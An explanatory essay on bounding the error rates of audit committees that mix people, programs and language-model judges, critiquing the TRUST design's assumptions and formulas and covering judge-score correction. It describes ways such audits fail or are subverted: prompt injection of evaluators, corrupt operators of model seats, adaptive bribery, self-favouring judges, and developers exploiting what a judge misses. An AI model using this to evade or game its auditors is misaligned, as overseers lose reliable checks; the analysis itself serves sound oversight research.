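# Modelling auditors as adversarial or non-adversarial when bounding audit error rates

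## What a bound on audit error says and what it assumes about auditors

An audit of an AI system checks the system's outputs, reasoning or behaviour against a stated standard, for example that every step of a medical calculation follows from the patient's notes. Auditors often split this work among a committee of evaluators. Some are people, and others are automated judges, meaning language models instructed to grade another model's work, or deterministic programs that check arithmetic and run code. Each evaluator casts one vote, and a fixed rule turns the votes into a verdict.

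The audit error rate is the probability that an audit reaches the wrong verdict. Analysts can't measure it directly without knowing the right verdict on every item, which would make the audit unnecessary. Instead, they calculate an upper limit, called a bound, from assumptions about the evaluators: how often they err, whether they err together, and whether any of them is trying to make the audit go wrong. Most of the arithmetic is old and fairly easy, but people disagree about the assumptions. The same committee of five can have an error rate of 16% under one set of assumptions and 100% under another.

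### From votes to a verdict

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ran the simplest kind of committee, in which the most common vote becomes the panel's answer. Nine language models from seven model families read the same 1,000 pairs of sentences, and each voted on whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli scored the panel's answers against the majority view of 100 human annotators.

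An audit usually has only two verdicts, pass and fail, so it can approve something flawed (a false pass) or reject something sound (a false fail). Criminal courts can make the same two errors by acquitting the guilty or convicting the innocent. In both settings, the two errors rarely do equal harm. A false pass may put a dangerous system into use, while a false fail may only delay the developer by a month.

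If five evaluators are each wrong 30% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right when at least three of them are right. All five are right with probability 0.7⁵, or 0.168. Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or 0.360, and exactly three with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 0.309. The sum is 0.837, so the majority is wrong with probability 0.163, compared with 0.3 for a single evaluator.

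The voting rule determines how this error divides between false passes and false fails. Under a simple majority, both rates are 0.163. If the same five evaluators instead need four "pass" votes to approve an item, a flawed item passes only when at least four of them misjudge it, which happens with probability 0.031. But a sound item now fails whenever two or more misjudge it, which happens with probability 0.472. Advertising this committee as having "an error rate of 3%" would be accurate about false passes but would omit that it rejects nearly half of all sound work.

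### An exact probability and an upper bound

The figure 0.163 is an exact probability if every seat errs at exactly 30% and the errors are independent. Published guarantees more often use an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, which gives only an upper bound on the error.

The inequality concerns a sum of independent quantities, each confined to a known range. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, the probability that the sum lands at least t above its expected value is at most exp(−2t²/R), where R adds up the squared widths of the ranges. The same limit applies to landing t below. For votes, count 1 for a correct vote and 0 for a wrong one. Every range then has width 1, and R is just the number of seats, k. Five seats with a 30% error rate produce 3.5 correct votes on average. The majority goes wrong when the count drops below 2.5, a shortfall of at least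 1, so the error is at most exp(−2/5) = exp(−0.4), about 0.67. For any error rate ε below one half, the general version is

error ≤ exp(−2k(0.5 − ε)²).

Hoeffding's formula therefore bounds the probability of a wrong majority at 0.67, while the exact value is 0.163. The bound is valid but close to useless at this size, given that a single evaluator errs only 30% of the time. The bound falls as the committee grows. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a design for auditing AI reasoning by committee, applies the same formula at the same error rate and reports bounds of 0.57 for seven seats and 0.19 for 21. The exact values are 0.126 and 0.026. To keep the probability of a wrong majority below 1%, an organiser would need 59 seats by Hoeffding's formula and 31 by the exact sum.

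Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound than the exact sum above, but it applies to more cases. The exact sum requires every seat to have the same error rate, whereas Hoeffding's inequality also covers seats with different rates, as long as the average is known, and scores between 0 and 1 as well as yes-or-no votes. It also makes it easy to calculate the committee size needed for a target error. The looseness of the bound is mostly harmless, since the organiser just hires more evaluators than necessary. A false assumption is much worse, because the true error can then exceed the bound.

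### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed why a committee can be right more often than an individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the result for voters who are each right with the same probability, above one half, and whose errors are independent. Under these conditions, the probability of a correct majority rises with every two voters added to an odd-sized group and approaches 1 as the group grows.

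Both conditions are stricter than they look. For an audit, "better than chance" should hold for sound items and flawed items separately. If 90% of the items are sound, an evaluator who approves everything unread is right 90% of the time. A committee of five such evaluators is no more accurate, and its false pass rate is 100%. When voters are worse than chance, the theorem's conclusion reverses, and adding voters makes the majority less accurate. Five voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority with probability 0.32, and 21 such voters do so with probability 0.17.

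Independence is the harder condition to meet. Errors are independent if, once the true answer is known, one evaluator's mistake gives no information about another's. A secret ballot doesn't guarantee this, because two evaluators who never meet may still read the same misleading document, learn the same faulty method, or sit in the same overheated building, and then a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other more likely. Errors could well be independent within a separate group of items that have misleading documents, but evaluators are likely to be wrong more often than right on those items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the theorem's independence and competence conditions, since finer grouping makes independence more plausible and competence less plausible.

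The five-seat committee's error rate depends heavily on whether its members make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 16.3% of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, it is wrong 30% of the time, and four of the seats add nothing. The five members make 1.5 errors per item on average, and a wrong majority requires at least three, so the majority can be wrong on at most half the items. This happens if exactly three members err together whenever any of them errs, and the committee then does worse than a single member. The limit of 0.50 doesn't assume independence, yet it is lower than Hoeffding's 0.67. Whether real panels come close to independence is an empirical question, but Kohli's nine models carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

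### Noisy, malicious and strategic auditors

All the evaluators so far, except the one who never reads anything, have been honest. A *noisy auditor* tries to answer correctly but errs at rate ε. A *malicious auditor* votes to make the audit wrong, and malicious auditors hold a share ρ of the seats. A *strategic auditor* casts whichever vote pays best, whether or not it is honest.

The last two need to be modelled separately, even though both may vote dishonestly. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) explains why. It studies services that computers with different owners run jointly, such as students in a dormitory backing up one another's files. Older theory classed the machines as correct or faulty and assumed a limit on the number of faulty ones, but that limit is not believable if every student gains by cheating a little. The paper therefore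 uses three classes: altruistic participants, who follow the rules even when they would gain by cheating; rational ones, who break the rules only when they gain by it; and "Byzantine" ones, who may do anything.

The fit with audits isn't perfect. The Byzantine class includes machines that are merely broken, while audit models usually give honest error its own rate. The class also includes rational participants who collude, so in audits too, the strategic model suits evaluators who each act in their own interest but is no longer safe once they collude.

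A strategic auditor has no fixed error rate. Pay a flat fee per vote and check nothing, and the best-paid course is to approve everything unread. Pay for accuracy, with enough checking, and the same person may behave like a noisy auditor. Money need not even come into it. The Stanford entry describes a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant is guilty, and who cares only about a correct verdict. Her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case four competent colleagues think the defendant innocent, so she should be less sure than she was, and perhaps should vote to acquit. If everyone reasoned this way, the jury would acquit a defendant whom all nine think guilty. (The reasoning undermines itself, since it assumes that the other eight vote sincerely.)

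### Three kinds of malice

A value for ρ does not determine what malicious committee members can do. Robust statistics distinguishes three kinds of data corruption that each have a counterpart on a committee. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) separates bad data points that arise independently, those that an adversary can coordinate but must fix before seeing the sample, and those that the adversary chooses after seeing it.

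*Independent corruption* means that each seat is corrupted at random, independently of the others. If a seat is corrupted with probability ρ = 0.2 and an honest seat errs with probability ε = 0.3, a seat votes wrongly with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and a majority of five is wrong with probability 0.389. For a single verdict, this corruption is equivalent to a higher rate of random error, so Condorcet's theorem and Hoeffding's inequality still apply as long as the combined rate stays under one half.

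*Coordinated corruption* means that one attacker controls a share of the seats fixed in advance. If the attacker has one seat of five, at least three of the four honest evaluators must vote correctly, and the audit is wrong with probability 0.348. This is slightly lower than the 0.389 under independent corruption, which sometimes hits two or three seats at once. If the attacker has two seats, all three honest evaluators must be right, and the audit is wrong with probability 0.657. Coordination does the most harm over a long run of audits. The attacker can have its seats vote honestly on 99 items and together for the wrong answer on the hundredth, so past accuracy is a poor guide to the item that matters.

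*Adaptive corruption* means that the attacker chooses which committee members to corrupt after seeing the committee. Suppose an organiser draws five evaluators at random from a pool of 1,000, and an attacker can bribe three people. If the attacker must bribe them before the draw, the chance that all three are on the committee is about one in 17 million. If the attacker can wait until after the draw, the three bribes always secure a majority. Only 0.3% of the evaluators are corrupt in either case, but that limit protects the audit only when the bribes must come before the draw. *A Lower Bound for Byzantine Agreement and Consensus for Adaptive Adversaries* (2020) describes the same weakness in computer networks that elect committees, where an adversary who sees the committee can corrupt all of it at once.

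How much the extra knowledge helps depends on the setting. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares an adversary who may corrupt a random subset of a learning algorithm's examples with one who sees all the examples before choosing which to corrupt. The two are essentially equivalent for efficient algorithms that must work for any distribution of examples, but for a single known distribution the gap can be arbitrarily large under a standard cryptographic assumption. These results are about learning, so for voting they are only a reason for caution. On the five-seat committee, an attacker who corrupts one seat in advance raises the error to 0.348, and one who sees how everybody will vote before flipping a correct vote raises it to 0.472.

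### Whom to distrust

A threat model specifies who may act against the audit, what they can do and what they know. For committees that mix people and machines, it depends largely on which of the two groups the analyst distrusts. Huang and colleagues assume that up to a tenth of human seats may be malicious and that language models are only noisy. Kohli takes human labels as the truth and measures the models against them. Distrusting everyone leads to the mathematics of Byzantine agreement, which usually requires a limit on how many participants the attacker controls. The protocol in *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (2025), for example, works against an adaptive attacker who controls fewer than a third of them. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, because honest participants who all share the same mistake will agree on it.

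| Who may be distrusted | What the analyst assumes | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | All seats are noisy, better than chance and independent | An error rate that shrinks towards zero as seats are added |
| People | Machines only make random mistakes; the malicious share of human seats stays under a stated limit | An error probability that holds up to that limit |
| Machines | Human labels are correct; machines may err in any pattern | An estimate of each machine's error rate, with a margin, for items like the ones people labelled |
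| Both | Any seat may be corrupt, but only so many at once | Agreement among the honest seats whatever the attacker does, with accuracy still depending on how often honest seats err |

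## The view that people may be malicious and machines only make mistakes

An organiser who worries that a committee's human members might be bribed, but not its software members, has to make separate assumptions about each group. Huang and colleagues built TRUST on this division in October 2025. Their version 0.1, released in April 2026, keeps the division and extends the design to leaderboards, data labelling and the control of AI agents.

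TRUST audits a language model's trace, which is the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Version 0.1 uses a clinical example to explain why checking the answer isn't enough. Two AI systems calculate a stroke-risk score for a 58-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat, and both correctly get 2. One system checks all eight scoring rules against his notes. The other compares his weight with an age limit, skips a rule, and infers high blood pressure from a kidney test even though the notes state it. An audit of the final score alone would pass both systems, but the second could harm a future patient.

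A language model divides the reasoning trace into segments, from the overall goal down to single calculations, and sends each segment to one of three kinds of auditor. Each auditor sees only a few segments, which protects the developer's trade secrets. However, Huang and colleagues concede that all the auditors can miss an error spread over several segments.

| Seat | Typical work | Error rate ε | Malicious share ρ | Cost per check | Share of segments |
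|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Arithmetic, running code, data formats | 0 | 0 | $0.001–0.01 | 60–70% |
| Language model | Logical steps of easy or medium difficulty | about 0.05 | 0 | $0.01–0.10 | 25–35% |
| Person | Strategy, hard steps, safety judgements | about 0.30 | at most 0.10 | $1–10 | 5–10% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the 30% error rate of people to variability and fatigue. People get the hardest segments, so this rate and the 5% for language models describe different work. Without that difference, the higher rate would look odd, since the people are meant to be physicians, lawyers and mathematicians. The formulas, however, set the rate by the kind of evaluator and not by the difficulty of the segment, so under them an organiser would always gain by replacing the experts with language models. TRUST proposes this only for simple segments, when the queue for human auditors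 grows too long.

### The reasons for the zero

The October paper gives this reason for trusting the machines: "Computer and LLM seats are verifiable, hence always correct." This is fair for a program that adds up numbers, because anyone can run the sum again, but it fails for a language model and contradicts the 5% error rate in the same paper. Rerunning a language model with the same settings can show that it cast a given vote, but the vote may still be wrong.

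Version 0.1 drops this argument for language models and openly states an assumption instead: "we assume no adversarial behavior for automated systems". But both versions begin by warning that a single auditor, whether a person or a language model, is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the evaluator in the material under review. The limitations listed by Huang and colleagues also include attacks that coordinate several types of auditor.

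Anyone can register as an auditor by depositing tokens, and the operator of a language-model seat supplies the hardware. A dishonest operator may be able to submit a different vote without corrupting the model. Setting the malicious share of machine seats to zero therefore assumes that their operators are honest, which is a much stronger assumption than that software has no motives.

The limit of 0.10 for people has a different basis. Huang and colleagues expect reputation scores and financial penalties to keep the malicious share below it, so it is a target for the payment scheme, not a measurement.

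### From seats to segments

Within a segment, all k seats are of the same kind and vote independently. TRUST stops auditors from copying one another by having each submit a coded fingerprint of the vote and reveal the vote only after everyone has submitted one. This does not prevent common-cause failure, in which one shared flaw misleads several evaluators at once. Version 0.1 recommends language models from different families to address correlated errors and suggests adding correlation to the formulas, but the proofs assume independence.

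A segment passes if at least two-thirds of the votes approve it. Huang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.66 and round up, so the quorum q is 4 for a committee of five. Their formula for the probability that a sound segment passes has two steps. It first considers every possible number m of malicious seats, all of which vote wrongly, and then every number c of correct votes among the k − m honest seats that would meet the quorum:

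p = Σₘ C(k, m) ρᵐ (1 − ρ)ᵏ⁻ᵐ × Σ_c C(k − m, c) (1 − ε)ᶜ εᵏ⁻ᵐ⁻ᶜ

Here C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m seats out of k. The outer sum runs from m = 0 to k and the inner sum from c = q to k − m.

This double sum is more complicated than it needs to be. It describes the independent corruption of the previous section, which acts like a higher error rate because each seat is right with probability (1 − ρ)(1 − ε) and the quorum depends only on the number of correct votes.

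The algebra confirms this. Since C(k, m) × C(k − m, c) equals C(k, c) × C(k − c, m), one can fix c and sum over m first. By the binomial theorem, that sum is (ρ + (1 − ρ)ε)ᵏ⁻ᶜ, the probability that the other k − c seats are all wrong. Writing a for (1 − ρ)(1 − ε), what remains is an ordinary binomial sum:

p = Σ_c C(k, c) aᶜ (1 − a)ᵏ⁻ᶜ, for c from q to k.

With ε = 0.30 and ρ = 0.10, a human seat is right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A pool of honest people who err 37% of the time would give the same results at every committee size and quorum. The formula leaves out coordinated corruption.

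The formula also counts every auditor's vote equally, while version 0.1 weights each vote by the auditor's deposit. An auditor who holds more than 34% of the deposits on a committee can block any approval alone, and one who holds 66% can approve anything. The derivation is therefore valid only when all the deposits on a committee are equal.

### The worked example, recomputed

Huang and colleagues illustrate the formula with five human seats, a quorum of four, ε = 0.30 and ρ = 0.10. They report a pass probability of 0.847, but the formula gives 0.391 for a sound segment. Exactly four correct votes have probability 5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 = 0.291, and five have probability 0.63⁵ = 0.099.

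The printed figure can't be right for these settings. By the previous section's calculation, five honest people with the same error rate and quorum reject nearly half of all sound work, and replacing any of them with malicious people can only raise that share. In the paper's example, about 61% of sound segments would fail, whereas the text implies about 15%.

The same committee is much better at stopping flawed work. A flawed segment passes only if at least four of the five members wrongly approve it. Each does so with probability 0.37, so the false pass rate is 5 × 0.37⁴ × 0.63 + 0.37⁵ = 0.066. A rate of 6.6% may be acceptable for a risky system, but it comes with a false fail rate of 61%.

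Larger committees don't solve the problem, because each seat is right 63% of the time and approval needs 66% of the votes. A sound segment passes with probability of about 0.28 with 101 seats and about 0.025 with 1,001. Adding seats helps only if (1 − ρ) × 0.7 exceeds 0.66, which requires a malicious share ρ below 5.7%. The TRUST bounds in the previous section, which fall as the committee grows, assume a simple majority and no malicious seats.

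Language-model seats look far better under the stated assumptions. Five of them, each wrong 5% of the time, pass a sound segment with probability 0.977 and a flawed one with probability 0.00003. Much of this advantage depends on the assumption that no language model is malicious. If language models had the same 10% malicious share as people, they would pass a flawed segment with probability of about 0.002, about 65 times higher, and a sound one with probability 0.844. The false pass rate is still low, but it assumes that malicious seats act independently, which is the mildest kind of malice.

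### What happens at 30%

The October abstract describes TRUST as "guaranteeing correctness under up to 30% malicious participants", and version 0.1 repeats the claim. If malicious people hold 30% of the human seats and honest people err 30% of the time, the average human vote is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, slightly worse than a coin toss.

On the committee of five with a quorum of four, a sound segment now passes with probability 0.175 and a flawed one with probability 0.200, so approval is weak evidence that a segment is flawed. A simple majority isn't biased towards rejection as the quorum of four is, but it becomes less accurate as the committee grows. A majority of 101 of these seats is right about 42% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 26%. At an honest error rate of 30%, the break-even point for a simple majority is a malicious share of two-sevenths, or 28.6%.

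The claim probably comes from the theory of Byzantine agreement, which Huang and colleagues cite for their two-thirds quorum. They state that the quorum gives correct outcomes when up to a third of auditors are "faulty or malicious". This holds if all the other auditors vote correctly. If honest people err 30% of the time, their errors alone nearly reach that limit. On a committee of five, the rule tolerates one wrong vote, but even if only 10% of auditors are malicious, the average number of wrong votes is 1.85.

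A defender of TRUST could answer that people check only 5–10% of segments, so a trace may still be audited correctly even if the human committees are useless. The next layer of the calculation shows that this is partly true.

### From segments to a trace

At the trace layer, each segment s has a weight wₛ. The trace passes if W, the total weight of the segments that pass, reaches W_β, a fraction β of the weight of all segments. Huang and colleagues bound the probability that W falls short of W_β in two ways, both of which assume that segments pass or fail independently.

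Hoeffding's inequality, applied here to segments instead of votes, uses only the range of each term. Segment s contributes between 0 and wₛ, so with μ for the average value of W,

Pr[W < W_β] ≤ exp(−2(μ − W_β)² / Σwₛ²).

The Chernoff bound also uses the pass probabilities pₛ. For any λ above zero, W is less than W_β exactly when e^(−λW) is greater than e^(−λW_β). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a positive quantity reaches some level is at most its average divided by that level. The segments are independent, so the average of e^(−λW) is the product of pₛe^(−λwₛ) + 1 − pₛ over all segments. The probability that W is less than W_β is therefore at most e^(λW_β) times this product, and the analyst picks the λ that makes this bound smallest.

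If a sound trace has 20 segments of equal weight, each with five language-model seats, and β is 0.75, the trace fails only if six or more segments fail. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this at 0.126 and the Chernoff bound gives 0.0003, while the exact value is 0.000004. The Chernoff bound is clearly the better of the two here, though an organiser with a computer could use the exact sum.

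All three figures concern sound traces that fail the audit. Version 0.1 states this in its proposition but puts the result under "provable safety". Its proof doesn't bound the probability that a flawed trace passes, which is usually the more important error for safety. An audit that passes everything would satisfy the bound, since it never fails a sound trace, and lowering β always improves the guaranteed figure. The October paper plots a false positive rate for different values of β, but the theorem doesn't cover that rate.

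The 20-segment trace can also pass the threshold when committees have caught flaws in it. If one segment is flawed and the committee catches it, the trace still passes with probability above 0.9999 because of the other 19. If five segments are flawed and the committees catch all five, the trace still passes whenever the remaining 15 all pass, which happens 71% of the time. A weighted total is suitable for judging whether most of the reasoning is sound, but not when a single error is dangerous, such as a wrong dose in a prescription.

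Version 0.1 has a stricter rule that deals with this. The trace must reach the threshold, every segment on the "critical path" (the chain of logic from goal to answer) must pass, and no contradiction may remain. The bounds ignore this rule, although it changes the numbers greatly. Suppose that programs check 13 of the 20 segments, language models check six and a person checks one, which is close to the shares in the table, and that all 20 lie on the critical path. A sound trace then passes with probability 0.391 × 0.977⁶, or 0.34. If the segment checked by the person is flawed, the probability falls to about 0.06.

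TRUST sends failed segments back for repair and audits them again, for up to five rounds by default. With a fresh human committee each round, a sound segment passes at least once in five rounds with probability 0.92. But the probability that a flawed segment passes also rises, from 0.066 in one round to 0.29 over five, if it comes back unimproved each time. The 0.29 figure assumes that all five rounds run, though the design can stop earlier if it detects no improvement.

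Under the threshold rule alone, the defender of TRUST has a valid argument. If the mixed trace is sound, it collects 13 of the 20 possible points from the programs, whatever the people do, so it reaches any β up to 0.65 even if every human auditor is malicious. The tolerance for 30% malicious people is real in this case, but it comes from giving people's judgements little weight and assuming that the programs are never wrong or corrupt. That low weight also means that a flaw in the strategy that only the human committee examines would not stop a trace from passing.

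### The error in the safety theorem

The main theorem extends the bound from one trace to all the traces in a period. If an organiser expects N traces and wants the chance of even one false fail to stay below a target, it is enough to keep the failure probability of each trace below the target divided by N. Huang and colleagues derive this condition, which is the same in both versions:

μ − W_β ≥ √(½ σ² ln(N / target)).

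Hoeffding's inequality requires the sum of squared weights, Σwₛ², in place of σ². The bound for a single trace uses this sum correctly, but the theorem replaces it with the variance of W, which is at most a quarter as large and much smaller when segments nearly always pass. The theorem therefore accepts a margin that is too small.

As a test, suppose the organiser expects 1,440 of the 20-segment traces and sets the target at 1%. The required margin between the average and the threshold is 10.9 segments if the condition uses the sum of squared weights (20), but only 1.62 if it uses the variance (0.44). A threshold of β = 0.89 satisfies the weaker, variance-based condition. At that threshold, a sound trace fails if three or more of its segments fail, which has probability 0.0099. The organiser should therefore expect about 14 false fails among the 1,440 traces, although under the theorem the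 chance of even one should be at most 1%.

In the paper, σ² is the "sup", or largest possible value, of the variance. This could mean the largest value over all pass probabilities, which would be 5 for 20 equal weights. The condition would then require a margin of 5.4, still only half of what Hoeffding's inequality requires.

The repair is simple, if a little expensive. With the sum of squared weights restored, the example needs a threshold of 0.43 or less. The exact calculation is more generous and allows β = 0.75, where the chance of any false fail among the 1,440 traces is about 0.6%. So the design can meet its target for false fails, provided the organiser sets the threshold by direct calculation and not by the theorem's condition. (The theorem's other parts concern the profits and losses of auditors.)

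### The vote-flipping experiment

Huang and colleagues tested TRUST on 200 samples from a public set of labelled reasoning traces. They compared it with six single language models and four ways of combining language models' votes. To simulate corruption, they randomly flipped between 5% and 20% of the segment-level votes. They report that TRUST's accuracy fell from 72.4% with no flips to 63.4% with 20% flipped, while majority voting's fell from 68.7% to 61.4%.

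The single auditors and the voting panels in this comparison were all language models. The flips therefore affected the kind of auditor that is assumed to be incorruptible in the theory. Nobody tested the case the theory is about, a minority of malicious people.

As corruption grew, TRUST lost 9.0 points of accuracy and majority voting lost 7.3, so TRUST's lead shrank from 3.7 points to 2.0. This contradicts the paper's claims that TRUST declines "more gracefully" and that its lead widens, which the paper presents as evidence of resilience. At 20% corruption, TRUST's accuracy also varied between runs with a spread of 3.8 points, nearly twice its remaining lead.

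A simple calculation suggests why. If a method is right with probability A and somebody flips a share c of its final verdicts, its accuracy becomes A(1 − c) + (1 − A)c, which matches the published figures almost exactly.

| Method | Accuracy with no flips | Accuracy at 20% flips | Calculated from flipped final verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST | 72.4% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Majority vote | 68.7% | 61.4% | 61.2% |
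| Best single language model | 67.7% | 60.5% | 60.6% |
| Unanimous vote | 45.6% | 47.4% | 47.4% |

A committee should be able to outvote a few wrong votes, so its accuracy should fall by less than the calculation predicts. But none of these committees did better than a single evaluator with the same starting accuracy. Perhaps the flips were applied to the committees' final verdicts, so the experiment couldn't have shown a benefit from voting. The unanimous rule's accuracy rose under attack because random flips raise any accuracy below 50%.

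The labels also contain errors. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, label each trace by looking for its first wrong step. They checked traces from 30 questions by hand, agreed with 83% of the "correct" labels and 70% of the "incorrect" ones, and estimated that about 75% of all traces had the right label. An auditor that never erred would therefore score only about 75% against these labels. An auditor could also score higher by making the same mistakes as Llama, so TRUST's lead of 3.7 points may not mean that it judges reasoning better.

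The labelling model's instructions also included the correct answer to each question, which an auditor normally lacks. When Zeng and colleagues removed the answers and the definitions of good and bad steps, the model's agreement with the researchers on traces labelled correct fell from 83% to 7%.

These results are hard to reconcile with an error rate of 5% for language models. The six single auditors disagreed with the labels on 32% to 48% of the samples. Wrong labels explain part of this disagreement, and the auditors were small general-purpose models, while version 0.1 calls for models trained specially for auditing. But if the error rate ε were 0.32, five language-model seats with a quorum of four would pass a flawed segment 3.9% of the time instead of 0.003%, and would reject about half of all sound segments.

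### Self-favouring judges and the student study

In another experiment, two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, each wrote reasoning traces for a set of 200 questions and then judged both sets of traces. The bias score was the judge's approval rate for its own traces minus its approval rate for the other model's. GPT-OSS-20B scored +44.4 points and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored −11.3. Huang and colleagues interpret the first score as favouritism and the second as excessive self-criticism.

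GPT-OSS-20B's traces may have been approved more often because they were better, since both judges favoured them and it is the much larger of the two models. Measuring favouritism would require comparing traces of equal quality. If the favouritism is real, it undermines the assumption of random error even without malice, because a judge's error rate would depend on whose work it is judging.

The paper says that TRUST removes this bias and is more accurate than other committees, at 34.1% against 16.9–30.5%. But its results table gives no bias score for any committee, and the score is defined only for a judge with its own traces. GPT-OSS-20B, the auditor with the largest apparent bias, was right 60.9% of the time when working alone, so on these questions an organiser would have done better to use it than a committee.

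In the only experiment that included people, fifteen doctoral students in computer science audited AI reasoning on 10 school-level maths problems, alongside language models and programs. Huang and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real cases caught (1 is perfect), and a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (0 is perfect). TRUST had an F1 score of 0.89 and a Brier score of 0.074, compared with 0.77 and 0.34 for people alone. The single language models had F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.50.

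This is the most encouraging result for mixed committees, though with only 10 problems, a few changed verdicts could move the scores a lot. The way TRUST cuts up a trace may matter more than the voting. When the researchers cut the traces at random or into pieces of fixed length, the F1 score dropped to 0.40. They ran those variants on GPT-OSS-20B, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from the cutting and how much from a change of auditors. The study didn't include any malicious students, so it can't show whether 10% is a realistic limit for people, or how a committee copes when some of the people on it want it to fail.

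## The view that people supply the truth and machines are checked against it

TRUST is designed to guard against corrupt people and assumes that nobody corrupts the machines. By contrast, statisticians who study automated judges usually take a careful human label as the truth and treat the language model as an imperfect instrument, like a medical test that misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people. Estimates of how common a disease is must allow for such errors, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction for them in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to automated judges.

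### Correcting the pass rate

The correction uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of sound items it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of flawed items it fails. An organiser estimates both from a calibration set, a batch of items that people have labelled and the judge has graded.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it passes 60% of a new batch. Some of these passes are sound items that it graded correctly, and the others are flawed items that it missed. If θ is the true share of sound items, then

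observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the share of sound items is (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. As a check, 50 sound items produce 45 passes and 50 flawed items produce 15, which makes 60 passes in 100.

The raw score was ten points too high in this case, but the error depends on the system's true score. This judge passes 30% of a batch containing only flawed items and 90% of a batch containing only sound ones, so its raw score is too high for systems with a true score below 75% and too low for those above it. Raw scores also understate the differences between systems. Two systems with raw scores of 60% and 72% have true scores of 50% and 70%. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, it passes sound and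 flawed items equally often, and the true score can't be recovered from the raw score.

Developers often report a single agreement rate between the judge and people instead, which can mislead. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can rank systems in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and grades other models by whether their answers match its own. One model gets the same 80 right plus five more, and another gets the same 80 plus 15 more. The judge marks every extra correct answer as a mistake, so the first model scores 95 and the better one scores 85. The judge's grades are right 80% of the time for both models, but its sensitivity is 0.94 for the first and 0.84 for the second, so an organiser who calibrates the judge on one model can't safely reuse the results for another.

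### Uncertainty from the calibration set

The organiser only has estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and the confidence interval has to reflect that. Lee and colleagues use this approximation for the variance of the corrected rate:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n judged items, Se is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ sound calibration items, and Sp is the specificity estimated from m₀ flawed ones. The first term comes from chance variation in the judged sample, and the other two come from calibration. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) on each side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly so that the interval works better in small samples.

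With 1,000 judged items and 100 calibration items of each kind, the example gives 0.50 ± 0.10. An organiser who treated the judge's error rates as known would report ± 0.05, half the correct width. Running the judge on a million more items would narrow the interval only slightly, because the calibration set alone contributes ± 0.09.

Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 repetitions with a judge of this quality. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained it, except near the crossover.

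The organiser can get a narrower interval without the judge. If people label 200 randomly chosen items, the interval is 0.50 ± 0.07, which is narrower than the corrected one. Reaching ± 0.05 takes about 384 human labels without the judge and about 640 calibration labels with it, even if the judge grades unlimited items. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 0.854 before its corrected estimate can give a narrower interval than the same number of human labels alone, and 0.93 if 90% of the items are sound. In a 2026 machine-learning conference poster, Lee and colleagues report that none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, has reached that standard.

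One clear strength of the correction is that it still works when the calibration set has a different mix of sound and flawed items from the batch. A popular alternative, *prediction-powered inference*, takes the judge's pass rate and adds the average gap between human and machine grades on the labelled items. If half the calibration items are sound and our judge passes 60% of the whole set, the gap is −10 points. In a new batch that is 90% sound, the judge passes 84%, so the alternative gives 74%, while the correction gives the correct 90%.

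But the correction assumes that the judge's error rates on sound items and on flawed items are the same in both sets. If the new flaws are subtler and specificity drops from 0.7 to 0.4, a batch that is half sound gets a raw score of 75%, and the corrected score is also 75%. An audited developer who learns what the judge overlooks could cause this deliberately.

### Testing whether a system is safe enough

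A regulator may care less about the exact failure rate than about whether it is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the system's failure rate is at or above the limit, say 10%. The test certifies the system only if the data reject this hypothesis, and it is designed to have at most a 5% chance of certifying a system whose failure rate is too high.

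The test uses two random samples of the system's outputs, a small one labelled by people and a much larger one labelled only by the judge. Suppose people label 200 outputs and find 10 flawed, and the judge grades another 10,000. The judge has the same error rates as before, so on the human-labelled outputs it fails about 70% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones.

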